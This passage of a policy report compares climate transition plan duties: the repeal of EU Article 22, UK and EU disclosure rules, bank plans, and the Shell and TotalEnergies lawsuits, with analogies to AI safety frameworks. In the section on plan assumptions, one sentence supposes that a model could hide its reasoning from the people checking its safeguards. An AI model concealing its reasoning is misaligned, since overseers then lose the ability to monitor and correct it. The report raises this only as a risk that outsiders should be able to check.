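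The burden on authorities is a more serious point. The Commission estimated that the original directive would eventually cover about 6,000 EU companies and 900 foreign ones, an average of roughly 250 per member state. To check a plan's design, officials would have had to judge whether, for example, a chemical company's targets were compatible with 1.5 °C. American meat inspectors had struggled to judge much simpler plans. However, the higher thresholds would have considerably reduced the number of plans, and the Council's draft wouldn't have required authorities to assess their design. It would also have given authorities a new advisory role, which might have taken up some of the time saved.

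Of the reasons given for repeal, legal uncertainty has the most support in the repealed text. Article 22 named no decarbonisation pathway, and lawyers disagreed about what authorities could check, so companies had good reason to complain that they didn't know what they would have to do.

The EU could also have addressed this without repealing the duty. The Commission still had to publish guidance on transition plans, and the Council wanted that guidance to include emission pathways for individual sectors, which the Commission was already working on. With such a pathway, a cement company could at least have compared its targets with a published figure.

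The repeal may also create some uncertainty. Member states seem free to write their own rules on transition plans now that the directive no longer covers them. ClientEarth expects national rules to diverge and courts to decide more of what companies must do. It also warns that a company that reports a plan under the CSRD and then ignores it could face a greenwashing claim. Legal academics who wrote to the EU institutions in 2025 in defence of Article 22 made a similar argument about litigation. Both groups wanted to keep the article, and their predictions depend on claimants winning cases. A company that publishes no plan may well face less legal risk than it would have under Article 22.

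### The competitiveness argument

The broader case for Omnibus I was that regulation was holding European companies back. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) relied on a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, who found that the EU's rules on sustainability reporting and due diligence impose a major compliance cost. The Commission had also set a target of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25% for all companies.

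Little of this was about transition plans. The Commission described complaints about complicated supply chains and the risk of being sued, but the directive's right to compensation had never covered the transition plan duty in Article 22. The Commission and Parliament also stressed relief for small businesses. Article 22 did not cover those businesses, although large companies might have asked their smaller suppliers for emissions data.

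A better competitiveness argument is that if a European company closes a profitable plant under its plan, it may lose sales to a foreign rival that has no plan. Article 22 partly dealt with this by also covering foreign companies with large sales in the EU. But those companies would have had to plan for their worldwide business, which drew opposition from outside Europe. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU promised the United States to work to prevent the two sustainability directives from unduly restricting transatlantic trade. The statement specifically mentioned changes to the climate transition obligations.

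Parliament voted to delete Article 22 less than three months after the joint statement. The timing suggests American pressure helped, but it can't have been the only cause. The Commission had proposed weakening the article six months before the statement, and by June several member states already wanted to delete it.

Critics replied that the repeal would do little for competitiveness. ClientEarth argues that Draghi had attributed Europe's difficulties mainly to other causes, such as high energy prices, labour shortages and missing infrastructure, which a small saving on compliance would not fix. There is also a good argument for planning in the Commission's own staff document, which estimates that the EU needs about €620 billion of additional investment every year from 2023 to 2030 to meet its green goals, most of it from private sources. Legally requiring companies to state what they will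 invest, and when, would at least show whether that money is likely to appear.

### The argument from international law

ClientEarth also argued that the EU had a legal duty to keep an enforceable Article 22 and that deleting it would be a clear breach. It based this on the International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion, which found that states must regulate private companies' greenhouse gas emissions with "stringent" diligence, and that a state which fails to do so may be committing an internationally wrongful act.

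The conclusion goes further than the opinion, because the court required states to regulate companies effectively but did not require them to use transition plans. The EU can answer that it has binding climate targets and already limits emissions from power stations and heavy industry through its emissions trading system. That answer is weaker for scope 3 emissions, because the trading system does not cover emissions such as those from oil that a European company sells abroad. ClientEarth would therefore need to show that the EU's remaining climate laws are inadequate as a whole, and the repeal of one article is only part of that case.

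ClientEarth reported in 2026 that campaign groups and businesses were considering a challenge before the EU's Court of Justice. Alberto Alemanno, a law professor quoted in its article, warned that if the court annulled Omnibus I, the original directive could return, including the obligation to adopt and carry out a transition plan. Companies that had stopped preparing would then have to start again.

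### How the Commission prepared the proposal

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found in November 2025 that the Commission had committed maladministration in preparing Omnibus I and two unrelated sets of proposals, on migrant smuggling and farming. Her *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) describes how the Commission prepared Omnibus I without the impact assessment and public consultation that its own rules normally call for before a major proposal. The Commission justified this on the grounds that the matter was urgent.

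The Commission replied that its rules are not legally binding and allow exceptions in urgent cases. It said it needed to propose the delay and the simplification together because the economy was deteriorating and companies would soon have to comply with the two directives. This explains the rush to propose a delay better than the rush to change the directives' content. Once the delay became law in April 2025, no company would have had to comply with the due diligence directive until more than three years later.

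The complainants also argued that the Commission's case was contradictory. The Commission relied partly on the impact assessment for the original directive, which had supported broad obligations. They said that if circumstances had changed enough to justify rewriting the law, the old assessment was out of date.

Other details also suggest haste. The Commission gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the proposal, though even its fast-track procedure allows 48. EU law requires the Commission to check every proposal against the EU's climate goals. The Commission insisted that it had done so, but the Ombudsman found no clear record of the check. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed the case in June 2026. The Commission had agreed to record its reasons whenever it skips steps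 in future, though the Ombudsman thought its promises still lacked detail.

Her finding is about the Commission's proposal, which kept the obligation to adopt a plan. Parliament introduced the deletion later, so the finding doesn't show that the deletion was improper. It does mean that lawmakers voted on the deletion without an official estimate of its effect on emissions or costs.

In *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU examined whom the lawmakers had listened to. It analysed published records of lobby meetings and, after 17 months, obtained the list of participants in a closed roundtable that the Commission held on 6 February 2025, shortly before it presented the proposal. At least two-thirds of the 110 organisations on the list represented business interests, and only 13 described themselves as non-governmental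 organisations. Apart from EU-level associations and organisations from outside the EU, the participants came from just 12 of the 27 member states.

The pattern continued afterwards. Fewer than one in ten of the meetings held by Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner in charge of simplification, and his staff, and by Jörgen Warborn, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, were with non-governmental organisations, and less than 4% were with organisations representing small businesses. In 2025, Warborn had more meetings with organisations with US ties than with those of any other country, including his own, Sweden.

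Meeting counts show who had access, but not whose arguments changed the law. Businesses also have more lobbyists than campaign groups, so some imbalance in meetings would appear for almost any economic legislation. Kergueno and colleagues' most direct evidence of influence comes from ExxonMobil, which met Dombrovskis the day before the roundtable and later claimed that the directive had been "modified because of our advocacy". The company may have exaggerated its success, and the proposal that followed the roundtable did not delete Article 22. Still, the final law gave large companies more than the Commission had originally offered.

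### Why the duty was easy to repeal

No company ever had to comply with Article 22, so its repeal provides no evidence on whether the article would have cut emissions or been worth its cost. The Commission acknowledged in February 2025 that it could not evaluate a directive that companies had not yet applied. The repeal does show how a plan duty can lose political support before it takes effect.

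The long delay before the duty applied was a serious weakness. The EU adopted the directive in June 2024, but the largest companies had until July 2027 to comply and others until July 2029. In the meantime, opponents could point to forecasts of the plans' cost, while supporters had no results to show. No authority was inspecting transition plans yet, and probably few companies had spent enough on compliance to want their competitors held to the same rule. By contrast, the first companies were already publishing reports under the CSRD in early 2025, and the reporting obligation survived for the largest companies.

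Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the supply chain obligations hadn't applied yet either, and they survived. The difference may be that several member states already had their own supply chain laws, and the Commission defended the directive as a way to harmonise them. Businesses had some reason to want a common EU rule on supply chains, because without one they would have faced a different law in each of those countries. Hardly any member states had their own version of Article 22, so deleting it left most businesses with no transition plan duty.

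Article 22 also lacked a group that would clearly lose from its repeal. A trade union can name the workers a supply chain law protects, but the benefit of one company's lower emissions is spread across the world and over many decades. Investors use transition plans and might have defended the article, but they could still read about the plans in CSRD reports. That left mainly environmental groups and academics to defend it.

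The vague standard made Article 22 harder to defend. A company could imagine an authority ordering it to close a profitable plant, while some environmental lawyers worried that authorities would only ever check the paperwork. The Council tried to reassure companies by weakening the text, but each change also left supporters with less to defend. By the December negotiations, the Council's alternative to deletion was a plan with optional contents that no company would need until 2031. The governments that had wanted to keep Article 22 probably lost very little by giving that up.

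A legislature that imposes a plan duty on AI developers could avoid some of these problems. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, which was practical because several large developers had already published safety frameworks. If states pass different laws, developers may also want a common federal rule, although they will have an incentive to lobby for a weak one. Finding a constituency for the duty would be harder, because nobody can identify the people whom a safety framework has saved from a catastrophe. Developers, however, know exactly how much money they lost by delaying a release.

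## Disclosure-based and supervised plan regimes in the UK and the EU

Even after the repeal of Article 22, EU law still requires large companies to report on any transition plan they have, and banks to draw up plans for the financial risks they face from climate change. The UK has relied on disclosure from the start, although its government has considered going further.

A disclosure duty requires a company to publish its plan or admit that it has none, and relies on others to react. A pension fund might sell its shares, a lender might charge it more, or a journalist might compare this year's plan with last year's. The duty therefore has little effect on a company whose investors and customers don't care about its emissions. The regulator has to check only whether the company has reported what the rules require and whether its statements are true, not whether its targets are high enough,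 so the duty is much cheaper to supervise than Article 22 would have been.

### The UK's taskforce and what followed

The British finance ministry launched the Transition Plan Taskforce in March 2022 to develop a "gold standard" for these disclosures, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Across the board climate transition planning*. The group finished its voluntary framework for companies in October 2023. *The TPT Disclosure Framework* (2023) divides its three principles into five elements and 19 sub-elements.

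| Principle | Element | What the company discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | Foundations | Strategic ambition; business model and value chain; key assumptions and external factors |
| Action | Implementation strategy | Business operations; products and services; policies and conditions; financial planning |
| Action | Engagement strategy | Work with the value chain; with industry; with government, communities and civil society |
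| Accountability | Metrics and targets | Operational and governance metrics; financial metrics; greenhouse gas metrics; carbon credits |
| Accountability | Governance | Board oversight; management roles; culture; incentives and pay; skills and training |

Under ambition, a supermarket chain might state that it aims to halve its emissions by 2035, assuming the electricity grid gets cleaner. Under action, it would describe how it will replace its refrigerators, what that will cost, and what it will ask of the farmers who supply it. Under accountability, it would say which figures it will report each year and whether its executives' pay depends on them.

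The assumptions may be the most useful item, because they let readers see when a plan no longer makes sense. If the grid is no cleaner in 2030, readers will know that the supermarket's target is at risk, even if the company says otherwise. An AI developer could similarly state that its safeguards depend on being able to read a model's reasoning. Outsiders would then have grounds to question the plan if researchers found that the model could hide what it was doing.

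In June 2024 the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the international reporting standard IFRS S2, took over the taskforce's disclosure materials. A year later it published guidance on reporting transition plans under that standard. This gave the British framework a worldwide audience but did not create a duty to have a plan. It also narrowed the framework's purpose somewhat. IFRS S2 is meant to inform investors about how climate change will affect the company, whereas the taskforce had also asked companies how they would contribute to the transition of the whole economy.

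The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising to make financial institutions and the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London stock market, develop and carry out transition plans in line with the 1.5 °C climate goal. Once Labour was in government, the energy ministry (DESNZ) sought views on how to do this in its *Transition plan requirements consultation* (2025), which closed on 17 September 2025. Under the weakest option, a company that had published no plan would only have to explain why. A stronger option would require the company to develop and disclose a plan. The ministry also asked whether companies should have to carry out their plans, and whether the plans should have to align with the national goal of net zero by 2050.

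The law firm Linklaters notes that the UK needs about £130 billion of investment in the transition each year until 2050, most of it private, and that the government wanted plans to give investors credible information. Any decision also had to fit the government's ambition to cut the cost of regulation for business by 25%, and the two aims are hard to combine.

The ministry had still not made transition plans mandatory more than a year later. BusinessGreen's *Now is the time to deliver* (2026) reported on 5 November that campaigners were urging the prime minister to honour a promise from the COP26 climate summit in 2021.

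In January 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates listed companies, proposed requiring them to report under a new UK climate standard based on IFRS S2. On 30 September it dropped the proposed requirement and kept the existing "comply or explain" approach, as Ingham reports in *FCA drops plan for mandatory climate risk reporting by listed firms* (2026). Some respondents had argued that compulsory reporting would harm Britain's competitiveness and burden small companies disproportionately. The new rules cover accounting periods that start from January 2027, so the first reports will appear in 2028.

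Under the FCA's *UK Listing Rules (Sustainability Reporting Standards Disclosure) Instrument 2026*, a company that does not follow the climate standard must summarise the requirements it has not met, give its reasons, and describe any steps it is taking to meet them later. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Listed issuers*, the January proposal would also have required a separate statement saying whether the company had a transition plan and where to find it, or explaining why it had none. The final rules appear to keep the first part of that statement outside the comply-or-explain option, so a company that declines to report against the climate standard would still have to say whether it has published a plan.

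The FCA expects investors to demand climate information wherever it matters to a company's business, and Ingham quotes its view that the existing approach has "supported high levels of disclosure". That argument is reasonable for risks to the company's own profits but much weaker for harm the company does to other people, because investors may have no financial reason to ask about it. High levels of disclosure also don't guarantee clarity. In an earlier review, which Clifford Chance quotes, the FCA found that companies' net-zero reporting was often unclear and in some cases risked being misleading.

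### What EU companies must report after the repeal

The EU's reporting directive, the CSRD, now covers companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million, the thresholds Article 22 once used. They report under detailed standards drafted by EFRAG, which advises the Commission. The Commission adopted a simplified set in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), EFRAG's draft removed 61% of the compulsory data points. Companies must use the new standards from the 2027 financial year and may use them for 2026.

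The requirement on transition plans, known as E1-1, survived the cuts. Under EFRAG's *ESRS E1* (2026), a company with a plan must describe its targets, its main ways of cutting emissions, its key actions and the money behind them. It must also state:

- how the plan will make its business model compatible with 1.5 °C and with EU climate neutrality by 2050;
- what it invested in coal, oil and gas during the year;
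- which assumptions and outside developments the plan depends on;
- how emissions locked in by its existing plants and products could defeat the plan;
- what progress it has made.

A company without such a plan must disclose this and say whether and when it expects to adopt one, though it can answer that it doesn't expect to. The standard sets a minimum for what counts as a plan, so a company with a net-zero slogan but no targets or funding must report that it has no plan.

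The Commission added a requirement to EFRAG's draft that a company whose targets are not compatible with 1.5 °C must explain this and show how the targets compare with reference values. The Belgian auditors' institute (IBR-IRE) concludes in *EC Delegated Regulation on Revised ESRS (3 July 2026) vs EFRAG* that companies may still report plans that miss the goal, provided they are open about the gap. Article 22 would have required them to aim to close it.

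Some of the detailed rules are stricter than Article 22 was. Companies can't count carbon credits towards their targets, and a company that has only an intensity target must also disclose the total emissions that the target implies. Readers can then see whether planned growth in production will raise total emissions, but the rules don't prevent such an increase. The meaning of "compatible" also remains open to argument, since EFRAG left the term undefined on the Commission's recommendation, according to its *Log of Amendments by Standard* (2025).

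### The plans that banks must have

The sixth Capital Requirements Directive (CRD VI), part of the EU law meant to keep banks solvent, required banks to have a transition plan in place by 11 January 2026, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody's *Prudential transition plans under the Capital Requirements Directive*. The plan must deal with the financial risks that environmental, social and governance factors create for the bank, including those that arise as the EU moves towards climate neutrality.

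The European Banking Authority (EBA) set out the details in guidelines. Linklaters' *EU EBA final report on guidelines on the management of ESG risks* lists specific timelines, quantifiable intermediate targets and milestones, and a horizon of at least ten years. Small and simple banks have until January 2027 to follow the guidelines.

Supervisors assess whether each plan is robust during their regular review of a bank's capital, governance and main risks. The European Central Bank does this for the largest banks and national authorities do it for the rest. If a supervisor finds the risks too high, CRD VI allows it to require changes to the bank's strategy or risk management, including stronger targets in the plan. The supervisor can also require the bank to hold more capital. These powers cover the bank's conduct as well as its written plan, whereas Article 22 had left unclear whether its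 requirements covered conduct too.

Outsiders see much less of banks' plans. The French bank Natixis, in *EBA's newly released transition plan guidelines*, says the information stays private unless a bank chooses to publish it. The law firm Freshfields, in *Managing ESG risks in an evolving regulatory landscape*, says the plans are subject to reporting under the EU's capital requirements regulation. Both are probably right, because that regulation requires banks to publish certain figures on climate risk but not the whole plan.

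These plans are meant to protect the bank from losses, which often has little to do with cutting emissions. Suppose a bank has lent €400 million to a coal power company until 2035 and fears that rising carbon prices will bankrupt the borrower. The bank can sell the loan to an investment fund. This removes the bank's risk and satisfies its supervisor, but the power station burns as much coal as before. Suppose a steelmaker then asks the same bank for €400 million to replace a blast furnace with a hydrogen furnace. The loan would help cut emissions, but because the technology is new, it might be riskier than the coal loan.

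Weaker climate policy can even make a bank's plan easier to satisfy. If governments abandoned carbon pricing, the coal company would be more likely to repay its loan. Floods and heat would eventually cause the bank more losses, but many would come after its current loans ended.

In *Response to consultation on draft Guidelines on the management of ESG risks*, the campaign group Finance Watch accepted that the two kinds of plan have different purposes but wanted them to share criteria, methods, assumptions and targets. The EBA expects a bank's risk plan to be consistent with any plan it prepares under other EU laws. While Article 22 existed, this would have tied the risk plan to a climate goal, but since its repeal a bank can avoid the link by not preparing another plan.

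An AI law would have the same gap if it required developers to plan only for their own financial exposure. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a developer worth $100 billion has no financial reason to distinguish an accident that would cost the public $200 billion from one that would cost $2 trillion.

The bank duty was probably easier to keep because it added a topic to a review that supervisors already conducted. Governments also have a direct interest in the duty, since taxpayers may have to pay when a large bank fails.

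### The regimes compared

| | Article 22 (2024 text, repealed) | EU reporting standard E1-1 | UK listing rules from 2027 | CRD VI, for banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a plan exist? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Must it align with a climate goal? | Yes, through best efforts | No, but the company must explain a gap | No | No, it must address risks to the bank |
| Must the company carry it out? | Yes, through best efforts | No, but it must report progress | No | Yes, in effect; the supervisor can require changes |
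| Who checks? | National authority, at least on adoption and design | Auditor and national authorities | FCA | European Central Bank or national supervisor |
| What sanction? | Orders, and fines with a maximum of at least 5% of turnover | National penalties for faulty reporting | Censure or fine for breaking the listing rules | Orders, extra capital, fines |

These entries come from legal texts, which set out what a company must do and what an authority may do if it doesn't, but not how often the authority will act. The UK rules could turn out to be strict or to demand very little, depending on whether the FCA accepts a one-line explanation from a company that reports nothing. The FCA doesn't plan to publish details of its supervisory approach until the second half of 2027.

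Companies may also do more than the text requires. E1-1 doesn't require any EU company to have a plan, yet EFRAG found that 69% of the companies it studied disclosed one for 2025, up from 55% for 2024. Carrilho, in *Climate Transition Plan Disclosure Rises to 69% Among EU Companies* (2026), adds that the share also rose among companies that appeared in both years. Some companies may have written a plan to avoid telling investors that they had none. But large companies also spent 2025 expecting that Article 22 might still apply to them in some form, so the reporting duty can't explain the whole increase. The figures also don't measure the quality of the plans.

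### Why liability can make companies say less

A disclosure duty is worth little if companies can lie, so the law punishes false statements. But a transition plan consists mostly of statements about the future, which can turn out to be wrong even if the company made them honestly.

Suppose a steelmaker is 70% confident of opening a hydrogen furnace by 2030. If it publishes that date and misses it, it estimates a one-in-three chance of a lawsuit that would cost £6 million to defend, even if it wins. The expected legal cost of publishing the date is 0.3 × 1/3 × £6 million, or £600,000. If publishing the date would save only £400,000 in borrowing costs, the company does better to write that it is "exploring hydrogen options", a phrase nobody can sue over or use to check its progress in 2028.

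UK law limits the legal risk for honest companies. A listed company owes investors compensation for a false statement in its published reports only if a senior manager knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. The test for omissions is even harder to meet, because a manager must have known that the omission was a dishonest concealment. These rules ultimately protect companies that make honest forecasts, though not from the cost of defending them, and they make silence safer than a precise promise. The taskforce evidently expected companies to worry about this, since it published separate guidance on the legal considerations, as IAS Plus notes in *Transition plan Taskforce publishes its finalised Disclosure Framework and supporting guidance*.

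IBR-IRE explains that under the EU standards, when a company revises an estimate of future financial effects, the earlier figure does not automatically count as an error if it was reasonable and well supported at the time. The standards also let companies leave out information that would seriously damage their commercial position. Companies must reconsider this exemption every year and disclose each time they use it, so readers at least know that something is missing.

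Bank supervision avoids much of the problem because a bank can give its supervisor a pessimistic forecast without publishing it. Confidential reporting would suit some AI risks for the same reason. A developer that published the weaknesses in its protection against model theft would help thieves, but a regulator needs to know about them. The public would then have to trust the regulator to act on the confidential reports.

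## What courts have ordered companies to do about climate plans

Like regulators, campaign groups can try to enforce climate plans. They have taken companies to court, and judges have had to decide how much they can order a company to do. Two cases against oil companies have gone furthest. In the Netherlands, the environmental group Milieudefensie sued Shell under a general duty of care that no statute spells out. In France, four associations and the City of Paris sued TotalEnergies under a statute that requires large companies to make a plan and carry it out. In the latest judgment in each case, the judges accepted that the company is responsible for doing something about its customers' emissions but declined to say by how much those emissions must fall.

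### Shell's duty of care

Under the Dutch Civil Code, a company can act unlawfully without breaking any specific rule if it breaches an unwritten standard of proper conduct. Milieudefensie argued that Shell was breaching this standard by cutting its emissions too slowly. On 26 May 2021 the District Court of The Hague agreed. It ordered Shell to cut the carbon dioxide emissions of its whole group by a net 45% by the end of 2030, compared with 2019, according to Taylor Wessing's *Will the judgment of the Court of Appeal mark a pivotal shift* (2024). The order included scope 3 emissions, such as those from petrol burned in customers' cars, but Shell could choose how to comply.

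The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order on 12 November 2024, though Milieudefensie won part of the argument. The judges used legislation, human rights and international guidelines for companies, some of which Shell had endorsed, to work out what the unwritten standard requires. Human rights treaties mainly bind states, but Dutch judges use the values in them to interpret open standards like this one. A company's duty depends on how serious the danger is, how much the company has contributed to it, and what the company can do about it. The court expected more of Shell than of most companies because it had been a major seller of fossil fuels for over a century.

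Shell argued that emissions cuts are a matter for legislators, who had already passed many climate laws. The court answered that neither the EU nor the Dutch legislature had exempted companies that obey those laws from further duties. A court could likewise find that an AI developer that complied with a safety framework statute still had further duties, unless the statute ruled them out.

Article 22 was still in force when the court ruled, and the court assumed that Shell would need a transition plan from July 2027. The article helped Shell more than Milieudefensie. The judges noted that EU lawmakers had not required every plan to contain an absolute target, and concluded that EU law did not oblige Shell to cut its emissions by 45% or any other percentage. The repeal of Article 22 probably doesn't change Shell's duty of care, because the court based that duty mostly on human rights and the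 international guidelines.

### Why the appeal court set no percentage

Shell avoided a court order on its scope 1 and 2 emissions because of its own plan. A Dutch court can order a company to prevent a future breach only if a breach is threatened. Shell had promised to halve these emissions by 2030 compared with 2016, which both sides accepted was more than Milieudefensie was asking for, and by the end of 2023 it had already cut them by 31%. Milieudefensie pointed out that Shell had weakened its targets before, but the judges did not think this outweighed a published plan and several years of progress.

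A company that had published the same target but done nothing could not have used this defence. An AI developer accused of neglecting a risk could likewise defend itself much better by showing test results as well as a framework that promised tests.

Scope 3 emissions were a harder question. The 45% figure comes from the UN's climate science panel, which found that global emissions must fall by about that much by 2030 to keep a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. The Hague Court of Appeal accepted the science but noted that 45% is a global average, so some sectors and countries will have to cut more and others less.

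The judges gave the example of a customer that switches from another supplier's coal to Shell's gas. If a power station cut its emissions from 1 Mt a year to 0.5 Mt by making this switch, Shell's scope 3 emissions would rise by 0.5 Mt a year while the world's emissions fell by 0.5 Mt. A fixed percentage reduction target would count that sale against Shell in the same way as a gas sale that displaces wind power and raises the world's emissions.

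The court then considered whether it could use a figure for oil and gas alone. Even in Milieudefensie's own comparison, experts' estimates of the necessary cuts by 2030 ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil and from 30.1% to 50.5% for gas. The International Energy Agency also revised its pathway between 2021 and 2023, lowering the fall in oil from 35% to 28% and raising the fall in gas from 18% to 23%. The judges were unwilling to turn such a forecast into a binding standard for one company, which was never its intended use.

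Milieudefensie also relied on the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a danger before scientists are certain. The court held that the principle did not help, because nobody doubted that carbon dioxide causes harm. The uncertainty was about what standard to apply to Shell.

A weakness in this reasoning is that when experts disagree about a range, a court can still order the lowest figure in it. The Dutch Supreme Court did roughly this in 2019 in Urgenda, a case against the Dutch state. Scientists had said that industrialised countries should cut emissions by 25% to 40% by 2020, and the court treated 25% as the minimum. As a last resort, Milieudefensie had asked for a 25% cut, which was below every figure in its own comparison.

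The appeal court rejected that request along with the others. The case did differ from Urgenda in some ways. The Dutch state's own targets for other years had accepted the need for similar cuts, whereas Shell disputed Milieudefensie's figures and argued that EU climate policy would reduce oil use by only 12% by 2030. The problem with coal and gas would also arise whatever percentage the court chose, because a government can balance a rise in one sector against a fall in another, but Shell is responsible only for its own sales. These are good reasons for caution, but they don't fully explain why the judges could not find even a low minimum.

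### The argument that competitors would replace Shell

Shell also argued that the order would be useless because other companies would sell any fuel it stopped selling. The appeal court discussed this as a possible additional reason to reject the scope 3 claim, which it had already rejected for lack of a usable percentage. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation* describes the argument as central to the court's reasoning, which gives it a larger role than the judgment does.

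Their finding was also narrower than a general claim that other companies would supply the oil if Shell did not. Only about a third of Shell's reported scope 3 emissions came from oil and gas it produced. The rest came from fuel it bought from other producers and resold. The 2021 order let Shell choose how to comply, so Shell could have met the order by reselling less.

Suppose a court orders an oil company to cut its scope 3 emissions by 45%. Those emissions total 900 Mt, with 300 Mt from its own wells and 600 Mt from fuel it buys and resells, so it has to cut 405 Mt. It can do this by giving up about two-thirds of its resale business, without producing less from its own wells. If other traders then buy the same fuel from the same producers and sell it to the same customers, the company will have obeyed the order without changing global emissions.

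Dutch law requires a claimant to have a sufficient interest in a claim. The court tested this by comparing the situation with and without the order. Shell's economic expert cited the collapse of Enron, a large energy trader, as evidence that competitors would take over any sales Shell gave up. Enron's bankruptcy in 2001 affected the oil market for only a few months because other traders took over its business. Milieudefensie replied that Enron was mainly a middleman, whereas Shell owns tankers, refineries and storage terminals that competitors could not quickly replace. The judges considered this irrelevant because Shell could sell less fuel and still rent out its tankers and terminals to whoever took its place.

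Milieudefensie's experts also cited research on what would happen if the United States stopped issuing new licences to extract fossil fuels. They estimated that world consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 units for every unit of lost American production. The court did not reject that estimate, but said that a national limit on production differs from a limit on one company's sales, and that other companies can replace lost sales more easily than lost production. It dismissed the idea that an order against Shell would discourage other investors, finding it too speculative.

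The court found that Milieudefensie had not shown that cutting Shell's resale business would reduce emissions, but it did not find that competitors would fully replace oil that Shell left in the ground. An AI developer could expect a similar dispute if someone asked a court to keep its model off the market. The developer's case would be strong if several competitors already sold equally capable models, and much weaker if its model could do something dangerous that no other model could.

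The case also shows a problem with orders that let companies choose their methods. Judges find such orders easier to justify because they leave management decisions to the company, but the company may then choose a method that improves its own figures without helping anyone else. An oil company can cut its emissions by selling a field to a competitor, and an AI developer could meet a limit on the risk from its own products by selling its most dangerous product line.

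### The Dutch cases still to be decided

Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Shell called a binding target ineffective and counter-productive. In its oral argument, Milieudefensie (2026) urged the judges to decide only what liability law requires of Shell and not to be guided by a view about society, presumably to answer the objection that emissions cuts are a political choice.

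The Supreme Court checks whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and explained their reasoning adequately (Insurance Journal, 2026). It doesn't take new evidence, so it is unlikely to set a percentage for Shell based on the latest scientific reports. If it found a serious error, it would normally send the case to another appeal court, and by then little time would remain before 2030.

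The two sides exchanged their last written arguments in July. According to Milieudefensie's *Shell's contradictions and our response*, the court's independent legal adviser, the Advocate General, should give an opinion by the end of 2026, and the ruling should follow in the first half of 2027. No opinion seems to have appeared by early December.

Milieudefensie brought a second case against Shell in April 2026. It objects to Shell's interests in 700 undeveloped oil and gas fields and asks for step-by-step emissions cuts between 2030 and 2050 (Milieudefensie, 2026). In the first case, the appeal court said that Shell's planned investments in new fields might conflict with its duty of care, but the court did not have to decide this because Milieudefensie had asked only for percentage cuts in emissions.

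The demand about new fields avoids two of the problems in the first case. It concerns production, which competitors replace less easily than resale, and a judge can forbid a company to open a field without choosing a percentage. The demand for step-by-step cuts will probably run into the same disagreement among experts as the first case did.

### The French vigilance statute

France passed its duty of vigilance law in March 2017, partly in response to the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which killed more than a thousand people making clothes for international brands. The law covers companies that, together with their subsidiaries, have at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. Each company must "draw up and effectively implement a vigilance plan" against serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment.

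The plan must contain a map of the company's risks ranked by priority, procedures for checking subsidiaries and suppliers, measures to reduce the risks, a way for people to report problems, and a system for monitoring whether the measures work. This requirement resembles a frontier safety framework more than Article 22 did, because it starts with the company's own assessment of what could go wrong and doesn't set a goal such as 1.5 °C. Like Article 22, it imposes an obligation of means.

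The law relies on private claimants for enforcement. Anyone with a sufficient interest can send a company formal notice that it is breaking the law. If the company hasn't complied within three months, that person can ask a court to order it to comply, if necessary with a penalty for each day of delay.

TotalEnergies published its first vigilance plan in March 2018. The associations objected that October because the plan left out climate change, and they sued in January 2020. The parties spent more than four years arguing over which court should hear the case and who had the right to bring it. The Paris Court of Justice (2026) decided the main issues on 25 June 2026. TotalEnergies had published six more plans since the case began. At that speed, a court reviewing an AI safety framework would be judging rules for models the developer had long since replaced.

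### What the Paris court found missing

TotalEnergies argued that the law did not cover climate change, and the public prosecutor agreed. The company said climate change has too many causes for one company to prevent, and that the EU had dealt with the subject separately in Article 22, which it was about to remove.

The court disagreed, because the lawmakers had meant "environment" broadly and had referred to the Paris climate conference in their reports. It held that repealing Article 22 did not affect the separate due diligence duties. It also read the EU directive's ban on harmful emissions as including greenhouse gases, whereas Buser had concluded that the directive's due diligence duties did not extend to climate change. Claimants in other countries can now cite the judgment, although a French trial court can't settle the meaning of an EU directive.

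The next dispute was about scope 3. TotalEnergies reported 34 Mt of scope 1 and 2 emissions for 2024 and 342 Mt of scope 3 emissions, which it expected to level off at around 400 Mt by 2030. Its vigilance plan dealt only with scope 1 and 2, so the plan's promise of carbon neutrality by 2050 covered about 9% of the company's reported emissions.

TotalEnergies said that its customers produce the other emissions and that it does not control them. The court reasoned that when a company extracts, refines and sells a barrel of oil, someone will inevitably burn it. It added that the company also influences the total through its investments and the mix of energy it sells. The court therefore found that the emissions result from the company's own activities and that the law requires it to include them in its risk map.

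TotalEnergies had fully disclosed the figure in its sustainability report, and it was ten times larger than the one the company had planned for. The court objected that a risk missing from the vigilance plan has no measures attached to it, and that nobody monitors whether the company is reducing it. This is a practical difference between a duty to disclose and a duty to plan, because disclosure rules did not require TotalEnergies to act on the gap.

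This reasoning does not settle whether competitors would replace any oil that TotalEnergies stopped selling. The Paris Court of Justice considered whether the oil the company sells leads to emissions, which it plainly does. It is much harder to prove that total emissions would fall if a company sold less, which is the question the Dutch judges considered for Shell. TotalEnergies argued that the cuts the associations wanted would be ineffective, but the Paris court did not need to rule on this because it refused to order any particular cuts.

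### The order against TotalEnergies

The court ordered TotalEnergies to add scope 3 emissions to its risk map, along with measures to deal with them, within six months of formally receiving the judgment. The order applies immediately, so the company must comply even if it appeals. The judges did not attach a penalty. The associations had asked for a daily penalty of 0.01% of average annual turnover, or €20 million a day for a company with a turnover of €200 billion.

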